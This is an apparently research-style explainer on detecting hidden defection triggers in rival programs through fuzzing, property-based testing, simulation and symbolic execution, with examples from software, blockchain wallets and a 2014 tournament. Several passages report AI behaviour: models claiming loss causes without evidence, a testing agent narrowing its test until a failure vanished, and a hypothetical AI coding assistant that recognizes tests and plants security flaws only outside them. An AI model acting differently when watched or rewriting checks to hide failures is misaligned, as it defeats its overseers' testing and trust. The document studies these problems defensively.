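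The prompt suggested that models test their changes, either with unit tests or by playing different versions against each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in only about 20%. In more than 65% of rounds, every model except the two Claude Sonnets made changes that nothing it had seen in the logs or its own tests justified. For o3, this happened in almost 80% of rounds.

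Models also explained their losses without evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in more than 17% of rounds on average, and in 46% of rounds in BattleSnake, a game in which snakes try to survive on a grid. A typical mistake was to read only the first lines of one log, which didn't reach the deciding moment, and then state the cause of the defeat.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. But the problem is easy to avoid with any model. The software that runs the model can require a test before accepting a new program and reject any claim about a rival that doesn't cite a supporting run.

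Feedback seems to help more when the rival's program stays the same. In another experiment, models climbed a ladder of programs written by people, playing seven rounds against each one and revising their own code between rounds. In its best of five attempts at Core War, GPT-5 Mini reached and beat opponent 260 of 264, although it had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models when they played each other. This may be because old results are a reliable guide to the next round against a fixed program, whereas a model opponent rewrites its program, making the earlier logs out of date.

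### Combining the rival's code with feedback from play

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a system that runs the tests automatically instead of leaving them to the model. It gives o4-mini the source of the other player's program and asks for the best reply. The process then has four steps:

1. Run the new program in a sandbox to check that it works. If it crashes or fails a test, return the error to the model.
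2. Play several games between the two programs and record every state, move and reward.
3. Use the errors and the record of play to revise the instructions to the model, and have it write a better program. Repeat this several times.
4. Keep the result fixed and improve the other player's program in the same way.

The model therefore reads both the rival's code and records of the rival's games against the model's latest draft. Once the model changes its draft, those games reflect the old version, so the system has to play new ones.

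*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports results for three small coordination games and a foraging game. In the coordination games, each player chooses one of three moves and both receive the same payoff, so a model can find the best pair of moves by looking at nine payoffs. The programs reached the best possible result almost immediately in all three, including one in which each player could lose 30 points for a mismatch. This left little for feedback to improve.

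The foraging game was harder. Two players moved around a grid and could collect food only by standing next to it and picking it up together. Some games came close to the best known score, but the average rose and fell from one revision to the next and dropped towards the end. At some steps, the program didn't run. The system therefore kept the programs from the sixteenth step, which was the best, instead of the last ones.

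These results come from the complete system, which used both the source code and the feedback, so they don't show how much each contributed. Separating them would require running the same games with only the code, only the feedback, and both. The players also shared their rewards in every game, so neither had a reason to hide a defection from the other.

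## Fuzzing for rarely triggered defection

A long repeated game has far more inputs than a player could think of trying, so a fuzzer generates thousands or millions of them and reports any on which the rival breaks a rule the player has set. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google used fuzzing to find about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects. All the experiments below come from ordinary software, and the figures for game strategies are calculations.

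### What to vary and what counts as a failure

In a repeated game, the test should mainly vary the other player's moves. It shouldn't make up the rival's own past moves, because they follow from how the rival played earlier rounds, and an impossible record could produce a defection that no real match would. If the rival draws random numbers, the test should also set the random seed so that the player can reproduce a failure. In a one-shot game, the test should vary the other player's source code. This is useful only while the player is still drafting its program, for example to learn whether spacing or comments change the rival's move.

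The player also needs a property, a rule that the rival should obey on every input. A mild property is that the rival never defects against a player who always cooperates. SPARC used this property for its labels, and the trigger program obeys it. A stricter property is that the rival never defects right after the other player cooperated. The trigger program breaks this rule, but so does a harmless strategy that never forgives a defection. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure as a false alarm if the program was never meant to satisfy the property. The player should therefore read the source before choosing a property. If the rival appears to play Tit for Tat, the stricter rule applies.

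The code below tests the stricter rule in a hundred-round game. `ask` runs the rival in a sandbox and returns its move, or raises an error if it gets no valid move.

```python
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

def check(other_moves):
    own_moves = ""                       # the rival's own moves
    for i in range(len(other_moves) + 1):
        seen = other_moves[:i]           # the other player's moves so far
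        move = ask(own_moves, seen)
        assert move == "C" or seen.endswith("D")
        own_moves += move

@settings(max_examples=1000, deadline=None)
@given(st.text(alphabet="CD", max_size=99))
def test_rival(other_moves):
    check(other_moves)
```

Hypothesis is a Python library for property-based testing, which checks a property on many generated inputs. It needs a test function with an assertion, and a description of the inputs, which it calls a "strategy". Here the inputs are strings of up to 99 Cs and Ds. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and when one fails, it shrinks it to a smaller input that still fails. The shortest history on which the trigger program fails is DCCDDCDC, so shrinking a single failure on a long history can reveal the stored pattern.

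Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, generates raw bytes and needs a function to turn them into an input, for example by reading even bytes as C and odd bytes as D. Atheris also adds instructions to the rival's code that record which branches each run takes. This puts the rival in the same process as the fuzzer, so the whole fuzzer has to go inside the sandbox. Because a hostile rival could then tamper with the results, the player should replay the saved inputs in fresh processes. Hypothesis can stay outside the sandbox and request one move at a time.

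### How coverage guides the search

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, divide fuzzing into five phases. With a coverage-guided fuzzer such as Atheris, testing a game strategy would look like this:

1. Prepare the rival's code so that each run reports the branches it took.
2. Start a pool with a few histories, such as CCCC and CDCD.
3. Pick a history from the pool, favoring those that seem most likely to lead to new code.
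4. Change it at random, for example by flipping a move, deleting a few, or adding part of another history.
5. Run the rival on the new history. Report the history if the rival breaks the rule, and add it to the pool if it reached a new branch. Then return to step 3.

How much coverage guidance helps depends on how the trigger is written. Suppose a rival checks for a 40-move pattern with 40 nested `if` statements, one per move. Each correct move opens a new branch, and the fuzzer saves the history that reached it. If the fuzzer then extends that history by one random move at a time, it needs two attempts per move on average, or about 80 for the whole pattern.

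The trigger program compares the whole pattern in a single step. A history that matches seven of the eight moves takes the same branches as one that matches none, so coverage doesn't indicate when the fuzzer is getting closer. Many fuzzers accept a dictionary of strings to insert into inputs. If the pattern is in plain text, the player can easily solve the problem by filling the dictionary with every string of Cs and Ds in the rival's source. This doesn't work if the program calculates its pattern.

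### How often random tests miss the trigger

An unguided fuzzer finds the pattern only by chance. Suppose each test is one random history of exactly *k* moves, and the rival defects after one particular history of that length, which ends in C. Each test triggers the defection with probability 1/2ᵏ, so *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ⁿ. The last column assumes 0.53 milliseconds per test, the time Wang and Zheng's sandbox took to copy a loaded program.

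| Pattern length | 1,000 tests miss | 1,000,000 tests miss | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Time for those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 8 | 0.02 | Almost 0 | 766 | 0.4 seconds |
| *k* = 10 | 0.38 | Almost 0 | 3,067 | 1.6 seconds |
| *k* = 20 | 0.999 | 0.39 | 3.1 million | 28 minutes |
| *k* = 40 | Over 0.999999 | Over 0.999999 | 3.3 trillion | 55 years |

A hundred such tests, the default number in Hypothesis, would miss even the eight-move pattern about two times in three.

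Each extra move in the pattern doubles the number of tests needed, so a player who runs twice as many tests can expect to catch patterns only one move longer. Böhme and Falk found something similar in more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 real programs. A fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time may require doubling the machines again.

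Choosing histories systematically works better than choosing them at random. The trigger program searches the whole history, so a single 98-move history tests 79 different stretches of 20 moves. A de Bruijn sequence contains every pattern of a given length exactly once, and for 20-move patterns it is 1,048,595 moves long. A player can cut it into about 13,000 overlapping 98-move pieces and add a C to each to expose any defection. Together, these histories contain every 20-move pattern, so they are certain to trigger the defection, whereas three million random ones would still miss it 5% of the time. This works only if the rival responds to consecutive moves wherever they occur in the match. It is also no use for a 40-move pattern, which would need a sequence of about a trillion moves, though a solver may still be able to work out such a pattern from the code.

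### What a clean result means

If the tests find no failure, the player can still put a limit on how common failures are. Suppose the rival fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs that the generator draws. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a player who runs *n* tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% for a thousand tests.

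The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A rival's author might make it defect once the other player has cooperated 20 times in a row, a trigger that is rare in random histories but common in real matches. A thousand random 20-move histories would miss it with probability 0.999, and the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate on such histories below 0.3%. Yet the rival would defect against a constant cooperator in every match of more than 20 rounds.

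A player should therefore draw some tests from likely matches, such as those between the rival and the player's own draft, and calculate a separate bound for them. This may still not be enough, because the rival's moves influence how a match develops, and some rivals can recognize a test.

The rule also requires independent tests, but a coverage-guided fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises as the fuzzer runs. Anyone using the rule of three should run a separate batch of purely random tests.

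### The chance that the next input shows something new

The rule of three uses only the number of tests, but the variety of behavior in those tests is also informative. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist counting species in a rain forest. Each input is an animal, and the path it takes through the program is its species. If many paths have turned up only once, there are probably many more that the fuzzer hasn't reached.

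The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes, makes this precise. It estimates the chance that the next input takes a new path as *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and *n* is the number of tests. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates it on a simulated codebook of three-letter keys. In the first 2,000 messages, 802 keys occurred exactly once, so the estimate was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new key.

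Böhme tried the estimate on a week of fuzzing of libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images:

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

The fuzzer found no crashes. In this setup a crash would show up as a new path, so the last column is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next input causes a crash. After one day, the fuzzer had found about 98% of the paths it was estimated to be able to reach, and after seven days it had found 99.7%.

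The estimate can be far too high when testers count branches instead of whole paths, because one run can reach many new branches at once. After one run through 23 branches, it gives a "probability" of 23. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the runs that contain at least one branch seen only once. On eight real programs, its median error was about a fifth of the older estimate's. Testers who stopped at a set level of risk would have wasted seven times as much time with the older estimate.

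For a short game strategy, the estimate can instead be too low. A thousand random 20-move histories would probably all take the same path through a program with a 20-move trigger. No path would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even though the trigger exists. The rule of three gives a more cautious answer of 0.3%. Böhme also notes that all such estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate.

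### A trigger that full coverage misses

Counting paths or branches works only if a hidden defection has a path or branch of its own. In the trigger program it does, because the defection has its own `return` line, and a coverage report would show that no test had reached it. But the author could write the same strategy like this:

```python
def quiet_trigger(other_source, own_moves, other_moves):
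    return "CD"[other_moves.endswith("D") | (PATTERN in other_moves)]
```

The expression in the brackets is true if the other player has just defected or the pattern has occurred. Python treats false as 0 and true as 1, so the function returns the first letter of "CD" if the expression is false and the second if it is true. It makes the same move as the trigger program on every history. Since it has one line and no branches, a single test on any history gives full coverage, even if that history doesn't contain the pattern.

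Ordinary software can have the same problem by accident. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in libpng, another image library, that appears only if an image has one particular width and several other properties. The code contains hardly any explicit checks for these conditions, so coverage can't guide a fuzzer towards them.

### How a language model can guide a fuzzer

A language model that has read the rival's program can suggest histories for the fuzzer's starting pool, such as ones that might trigger a defection.

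The model can also write a generator tailored to the rival's program. Suppose the rival defects if the other player defected exactly three times in the first 60 rounds. A random 60-move history usually has about 30 defections, and only one in 34 trillion has exactly three. If the model notices that the program counts defections, it can write a generator that first picks the number of defections, from 0 to 60, and then places them at random. About one history in 61 will then have exactly three, so the model can find the trigger without knowing the number in advance.

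A third option is to have the model add conditions to a copy of the program that check whether a run is getting closer to the behavior being sought. Locus does this for directed fuzzing, which tries to reach one specified state in a program. One of its targets was a bug in libpng that only images with a color palette can trigger. The model inferred that the palette has to come before the image data, and added three lines that end a run if the image data starts before a palette has appeared. With those lines, the fuzzer AFLGo reached the bug in 2.5 hours on average instead of 20.

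Zhu and colleagues tested Locus with eight fuzzers on a set of known bugs and report an average speedup of 41.6 times. A few very large gains account for most of that average. For the fuzzer SelectFuzz, the average speedup was 214 times but the median was only about 3. For AFL++, a widely used improvement on the fuzzer AFL, the average was 15 and the median about 2. The model cost $0.72 per target, and preparation took 8 to 23 minutes. Locus also helped find seven new bugs in programs that others had already fuzzed heavily. In 24 hours, AFL++ found two of these bugs on its own and all seven with Locus.

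Wrong conditions can slow a fuzzer down. Locus checks a new condition by using symbolic execution to look for inputs that would reach the target but that the condition would reject. AFL++ took 43 minutes to find one bug without added conditions, more than nine hours with unchecked ones, and 11 minutes with checked ones.

Adding conditions that show progress would help more than ending runs early, because most game strategies are so short that stopping early would save little time. For example, if a rival defects when a score calculated from the moves reaches 1,000, the model could add a branch to the copy for every hundred points. A coverage-guided fuzzer would then keep histories with higher scores and build on them. The model should confirm any defection on the original program.

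A fuzzer can also keep inputs that make the program behave differently, even if they reach no new code. In *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback*, Lin (2025) had GPT-4 write inputs for AFL++ and kept those that produced unfamiliar outputs, errors or memory states. The table shows the bugs each fuzzer found in three days, including LLAMAFUZZ, an earlier fuzzer that also uses a language model.

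| Program | AFL++ | Lin's method | LLAMAFUZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpng (images) | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| tcpdump (network traffic) | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| SQLite (database) | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The method cost about $15 per bug and found more bugs than AFL++ but fewer than LLAMAFUZZ. On a program that mainly did calculations, it raised coverage by less than 1% and found no bugs, so it may miss triggers hidden in arithmetic. The evidence is weak because the study covers few programs and its tables list both seven and nine bugs for libpng under what seem to be the same settings. In a program game, the player would also have to record the rival's variables, because the rival outputs only C or D.

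### Agents that write property-based tests

A model can also do the whole job, from choosing the properties to judging the failures. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 instructions to do this for Python software:

1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a function.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code or documentation clearly supports.
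4. Write a Hypothesis test for each.
5. Run the tests, judge each failure, and revise any test that raised a false alarm.
6. Report the remaining failures, each with a short program that reproduces it.

The agent produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them, drawn at random from the 80% that the model had scored highest. They judged 56% valid and 32% worth reporting to maintainers. Of the 21 reports with a top score on a stricter scale, 18 were valid. One real bug was in NumPy, a numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug.

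Naziri and colleagues compared this agent with Proptest-AI, an earlier method that asks a model for tests but doesn't run them. Both used Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including compilers and databases, and both cost about $2.20 per feature tested. In samples of 30 failures from each method, the agent had found 9 real bugs and Proptest-AI had found 4. The samples are too small to show that the agent is better, but they show that most failures from both methods were false alarms. These failures were unfiltered, whereas Maaz and colleagues reviewed only reports that the agent had already judged to be bugs.

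Another model filtered the agent's failures, and the researchers checked what was left and reported 180 bugs. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet responded to the rest. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. In the others, the program ran normally but gave a wrong result. A hidden defection also produces no error, since D is a legal move, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss it.

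Fuzzers built for one kind of program still explored more code on the two compilers and the database PostgreSQL, where the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% of the branches that the best specialized fuzzer did. But that fuzzer tested the whole program, while the agent tested only 30 features. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the fuzzer supplying inputs and the model supplying properties. A player could do this to a rival program by running a model's properties inside Atheris.

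False alarms are easier to handle in a program game than in ordinary software. A second run on the same history confirms whether a deterministic rival really defects, leaving only the question of whether the defection is a fair response to earlier moves. A model can misjudge that and then change the test so that the failure disappears. Naziri and colleagues saw something similar with a function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The agent reported a failure on one kind of input, but its final test no longer generated that kind. An agent that mistook the trigger program's defection for a punishment might stop generating histories that contain DCCDDCDC. The player should therefore have the agent save every failing history and list every kind of input it excludes.

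## Rivals that act differently when tested

Tests that find no defection are informative only if the rival acts the same way in a test as in the match. A program that can tell the two apart can cooperate in every test and defect when the payoffs count, so running more tests won't expose it.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coding assistant that might be trying to plant security flaws. The developer starts with even odds that the assistant is malicious and runs 1,000 tests. If a malicious assistant planted a flaw in 1% of tasks at random, it would pass every test with a probability of about 0.00004 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so a clean record would reduce the odds that the assistant is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. But a malicious assistant that recognizes tests and behaves well in them would pass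 every one, as an honest assistant would, so the odds would stay even however many tests the developer ran.

Ordinary products have done this. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges for several months after a firmware update, then began rejecting them, as programmed.

Programs can come to act differently when tested without anyone planning it. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to weed out fast reproducers by checking reproduction rates during test periods. The organisms evolved to slow their reproduction only during those periods. Something similar could happen in a program game if a language model wrote many programs and kept those that passed a fixed set of tests.

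### Deviations that the other player can't detect

Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about players who can change their programs unnoticed. In their model, each program receives an observation about its opponent, which may identify the opponent's program exactly, leave several possibilities open, or reveal nothing. Let τ₂(π) be what player 2's program observes when player 1 submits program π, and let run(π ∥ μ) be the move that π makes when it observes μ.

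Player 1 has "undetectable deviations" if, for every program π, every observation μ and every move *x*, player 1 could submit some program ρ with

τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π) and run(ρ ∥ μ) = *x*.

In words, ρ looks the same as π to player 2's program, but it plays whatever move player 1 wants. The definition for player 2 swaps the roles. The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, then

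{outcomes of pure program equilibria} = {pure Nash equilibria of the base game}.

The base game is the game without programs, and "pure" means that neither player chooses at random.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when each player can switch to a program that defects but looks the same to the other player's program. If both programs cooperate, each player gets 3. Player 1 could get 5 by making this switch, because player 2's program would observe exactly what it did before and still cooperate. If only player 1's program cooperates, player 1 gets 0 and could get 1 by making the same kind of switch. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium whatever they can observe.

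Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If a player sees only how a rival's program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's author can change how it behaves on every other input without the player noticing. The researchers conclude that testing can deter defection only if a program can't tell test inputs from match inputs.

Running the rival on one's own source code in a one-shot game, or on every possible history in a ten-round game, leaves no untested input on which it could act differently. The rival could still defect in the real game if something other than its official inputs revealed when it was being tested.

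The theorem's main condition fails when programs can read each other's source. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has undetectable deviations only if every program has at least one lookalike that makes the other move. If each program receives the other's exact text, no program has a lookalike, because any change to the code changes what the opponent observes. This is how CliqueBot can sustain cooperation.

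A player who has a rival program's source code may still not understand it. If the program hides its trigger behind a hash, a harmless version and a dangerous one can look equally innocent to a language model.

Partial information can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs that cooperated only if they were confident enough that their opponent was a suitable partner. Transparency ranged from 0, where programs learned nothing about each other, to 1, where they learned everything. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. These results depend on one answer to an open question about proof length. Under the other answer, full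 cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

### Tests that the rival can't recognize

Repeated tests are powerful when the rival can't tell them from the match. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an agent that faces one or more simulated tests before deployment and can't remember how many it has already taken. In this setting, even an agent that would rather misbehave does best by behaving well most or all of the time.

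The same calculation is possible for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player runs the rival *n* times and cooperates only if it cooperated every time. A rival that can't recognize a test has to use the same probability of defecting, *p*, in the tests and in the match. Its average payoff is

*u*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ(3 + *p*) + *p*.

With one test, this is 3 − *p* − *p*², so the rival does best by never defecting. If the rival got 10 instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, it would do best by defecting a third of the time with one test, about 6% of the time with two, and never with three. A rival that recognized the tests would get the full 10 no matter how many there were.

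### The 2014 tournament

In 2014, a LessWrong user ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs could simulate their opponents but not read their source. It was not quite a program game, but it shows how authors respond when they expect other programs to run theirs. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds, with the payoffs used here. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and this repeated until one program was left or the survivors tied. The organizer ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

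| Program | How it used or responded to simulation | Survived the first stage | Finished first, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheeseBot | Simulated future rounds and cooperated if its opponent would punish defection | 1,000 | 968 |
| DMRB | Treated opponents that simulate differently from those that don't | 1,000 | 968 |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot | Simulated the next round and defected if it would go unpunished | 968 | 963 |
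| TatForTit | Simulated the opponent's next move to choose its own | 36 | 32 |
| SimHatingTitForTat | Tried to punish opponents that used simulation to exploit it | 1,000 | 0 |
| TwoFacedTit | Tried to infer whether another program was simulating it | 999 | 0 |

SimHatingTitForTat played Tit for Tat as long as its opponent had done the same, and defected otherwise. It didn't look for signs of a simulation. It had the second-highest average score in the first stage, but it couldn't punish a defection in the last round. DMRB cooperated with it for 99 rounds and then defected, winning 302 to 297.

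TwoFacedTit ran its opponent against a program that simulates its opponents. If the opponent took more than 10 milliseconds to answer, TwoFacedTit treated it as a probable simulator and cooperated. Otherwise, it played Tit for Tat and defected in the last round. But a slow answer shows only that the opponent runs simulations, not whether the current run is one of them. TwoFacedTit would therefore usually have cooperated with a simulator in the real match too. Its author suspected that it did well mainly because it was so similar to Tit for Tat.

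DMRB ran its opponent against a program that never answers. If the opponent got stuck, DMRB treated it as a simulator and played Tit for Tat. Otherwise, DMRB searched several rounds ahead for the most profitable moves. Its author later noted that only three of the opponents didn't simulate, and thought plain Tit for Tat would have done about as well.

The most successful programs simulated their opponents to find out whether defection would bring punishment, and usually found that it would. In 963 of the 1,000 tournaments, the three finalists cooperated with each other in every round and tied. Trying to recognize or punish simulation brought no clear advantage. These results are weak evidence about other tournaments, because all 1,000 used the same eleven programs, most of them deterministic.

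Simulation didn't always predict the match, either. When TatForTit reached the final stages, it defected against CheeseBot in round 98. CheeseBot was supposed to predict such a move and defect first, but it didn't, and its author couldn't say why. TatForTit won the match by only 298 to 293, but the lost points knocked CheeseBot out.

### Differences that nobody intended

A rival can also change its behavior between test and match by accident. In one of the 1,000 tournaments, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot unexpectedly defected against TwoFacedTit in round 43. In another, TwoFacedTit unexpectedly defected against VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot in round 50. Both times, the two programs then defected for the rest of the match. TwoFacedTit used no random numbers, so players suspected that an unusual delay had pushed a simulation past its time limit. A player who had tested this pairing a hundred times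 would probably not have seen the problem.

The simulation tools can also make a rival's behavior in a test differ from its behavior in a real match. Before the tournament, a player found that the function for limiting a simulation's running time could give wrong results when one simulation ran inside another. Because of this error, one sample program cooperated in all 100 rounds with a program that defected every time.

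Random seeds matter when a rival makes random choices. In their work on unpredictable randomness, Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent that simulates the robot using its actual random numbers learns its next throw and always wins. If the simulation uses different numbers, the opponent learns only the probabilities, which are useless here.

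Even with the same seed, a rival may make different random choices if the software differs. Python's basic `random()` function is guaranteed to produce the same sequence across versions, but functions built on it, such as those for choosing or shuffling items, are not. A rival that uses one of these can make different moves on the player's computer and the organizer's if they run different versions of Python.

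A rival program that reads outside data, such as a file or web page, can behave differently whenever that data changes. Cryptocurrency provides the clearest example of the damage this can do.

### Simulating a blockchain transaction before signing it

Ethereum users send transactions to smart contracts, programs that can hold and move money. A contract's author may be a stranger and its code may be hard to understand, so many wallets simulate a transaction before the user signs it. Zengo's *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper* (2025) explains that the wallet runs the contract on a copy of the blockchain's current state and shows the user what would happen to their money. A language model does much the same when it runs a rival's program on its own program's source before submitting.

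Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, warns that the real result can differ because the state has changed, the contract behaves differently in a simulation, or randomness is involved. One user lost 143.45 ether, about $460,000, through the first of these, in a theft that Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* (2025) reported that January. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes how it worked:

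1. A phishing site offered the user a free payment of ether.
2. The wallet simulated the transaction and showed that the user would receive a tiny amount.
3. The attackers changed the contract's stored data.
4. About 30 seconds later, the user signed the transaction, which emptied the wallet.

The simulation was correct when the wallet ran it. Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets repeat the simulation just before signing and warn users when a result is old. This leaves less time for the state to change, but the state can still change before the blockchain carries out the transaction.

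Contracts can also recognize a simulation. Wallet maker Zengo tested other companies' simulators and described the results in *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions*. Almost all the simulators were vulnerable because they filled in some details of the blockchain with unrealistic placeholder values. A contract could check for such a value and behave well only when it found one. In Zengo's demonstration, the wallet showed the user getting about $30 for 10 cents, but in the real transaction the contract kept the 10 cents and paid nothing. The simulation harmed this user by making a bad offer look safe. Most of the companies quickly fixed the problem by using realistic values.

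Zengo still recommends simulation, because many thefts involve a malicious website that sends a harmful request to a legitimate contract. The contract isn't designed to hide what it does, so the simulation shows the loss in advance. Similarly, running a rival's program in a program game is most reliable when its author isn't trying to defeat the test.

### Making the test and the match alike

Even a player who tests with the organizer's own software can't copy the match environment exactly, because the organizer's computer may be busier or faster. The organizer can run the match in the same kind of sandbox that players use for testing, so that the match looks like a test. The organizer can also give every run the same fixed date and time.

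*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* considers the objection that a capable enough agent could always find an experiment that reveals it is in a simulation. This objection is serious for an AI agent with many tools, but much less so for a short strategy that can only read a history and return a move.

Fixed random seeds make a test repeatable, but authors who know the match seed before they submit can write a program that defects only on that seed, so the organizer should draw the seed after submissions close. Anyone who tests a rival before then can learn how often it defects, but not what it will do in the match.

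A hash of the submitted program shows whether anyone has replaced it since the test. It would have revealed that HP had updated its printers' firmware, but not that the new version would reject cartridges months later. The hash also covers only the program's text, so it would have given no warning of the Ethereum theft, where the attackers needed to change only the contract's data. The organizer should also hash any data files that programs may read, and freeze those files when submissions close.

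It is simpler to ban outside inputs. If the programming language has no access to clocks, files, the network or unrecorded randomness, a rival can respond only to the source and history it receives. This would also have prevented MeasureBot from attacking the program that ran it. But a rival can still recognize a test if the history consists of random moves, unlike a normal match between cooperative programs, or if the source is a short stand-in that looks nothing like a real entry. This is another reason to test with complete drafts and the histories they would produce.

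Finally, a language model can look in the source for code that inspects its surroundings. A Tit for Tat program doesn't need the date, the name of the computer, or the name of the program that called it. An unexplained attempt to get such information is reason enough to reject the program or distrust its test results, even if the player hasn't worked out how the rival would use it.

The player can check its reading of the rival's code by running the rival repeatedly on the same history while changing one thing at a time, such as the date, the seed or the machine's speed. If the move changes, it depends on something other than the official inputs. If it doesn't, the rival may still act differently for a value that the player hasn't tried, such as a date several months away.

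## Symbolic execution and machine-checked proof

Symbolic execution can work out a trigger from the code or show that there is none. The experiments described here all applied it to ordinary software. Program games have a separate tradition in which a program looks for a proof about its rival before choosing a move.

### The trigger program with unknown moves

Suppose eight rounds have passed. The symbolic engine, the software that carries out the analysis, gives the trigger program eight unknowns, *m*₁ to *m*₈, instead of eight recorded moves. Each can be C or D. The engine then works through the code:

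1. The condition `PATTERN in other_moves` depends on the unknowns, so the engine forks and follows both outcomes.
2. If the condition holds, the eight moves must match the pattern exactly. The path condition is *m*₁ = D, *m*₂ = C, *m*₃ = C, *m*₄ = D, *m*₅ = D, *m*₆ = C, *m*₇ = D and *m*₈ = C, and the program returns D.
3. If the condition fails, at least one move differs from the pattern. The history isn't empty, so the next `if` causes no fork, and the program returns *m*₈.
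4. To each path condition, the engine adds the behavior the player is looking for, which is that the program returns D although *m*₈ = C. It passes the result to a solver.

On the path with the pattern, the solver returns DCCDDCDC. On the path without it, the program returns *m*₈, so *m*₈ would have to be D for the program to defect. It would also have to be C, and the solver reports that it cannot be both. DCCDDCDC is therefore the only eight-move history on which the program defects.

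Repeating the analysis for every length from zero to nine moves covers the ten-round game and finds three more such histories, all nine moves long: CDCCDDCDC, DDCCDDCDC and DCCDDCDCC.

A fuzzer might need millions of random tests to find a stored 20-move pattern, but the solver can find it almost as easily as an eight-move one. The path condition has 20 equations instead of eight, and each equation determines one move.

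Hiding the pattern behind a page of arithmetic doesn't help the rival's author either. If the arithmetic uses only constants, the engine computes the pattern as an ordinary run would, because the result doesn't depend on the unknown moves. The one-line version of the trigger program has no branches, but the engine can keep the returned move as a formula and have the solver look for a history that makes that move D after a C.

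### Loops, hashes and code the engine can't follow

The method can break down on programs that are only slightly more complicated. This rival defects if the other player defected exactly three times in the first 20 rounds:

```python
def counting_rival(other_source, own_moves, other_moves):
    defections = 0
    for move in other_moves[:20]:
        if move == "D":              # forks once per move
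            defections += 1
    return "D" if defections == 3 else "C"
```

With 20 unknown moves, the `if` inside the loop forks 20 times, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. Each path matches exactly one sequence of 20 moves, so following them all is no better than running the rival on every sequence. At one millisecond per path, following every path would take about 17 minutes for 20 moves and about 35 years for 40.

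The difficulty of symbolic execution depends on how the program is written as well as what it does. Replacing the loop with `other_moves[:20].count("D")` doesn't change the rival's behavior, but an engine that has a model of `count` can treat the total as one formula and fork only at the end.

A cryptographic hash is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the rival hashes the other player's last 20 moves and defects if the result equals a stored value. To find the trigger, the solver would have to work backwards from the stored value to the moves, which cryptographic hash functions are designed to prevent. The alternative is to try every sequence, which works only for short ones. The engine can still show that a path leading to defection is unresolved, and the player should record that result as unknown rather than as a pass.

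Library calls are hard to analyze because much of Python's library is compiled code that an engine for Python can't follow. When a program passes an unknown string to such a function, it gets back an ordinary value with no link to the unknown, so the solver has no constraints to solve at later branches that depend on that value. *ConcoLixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) calls this "symbolic downgrading". Even when the link survives, solvers often can't handle regular expression matching or decoding.

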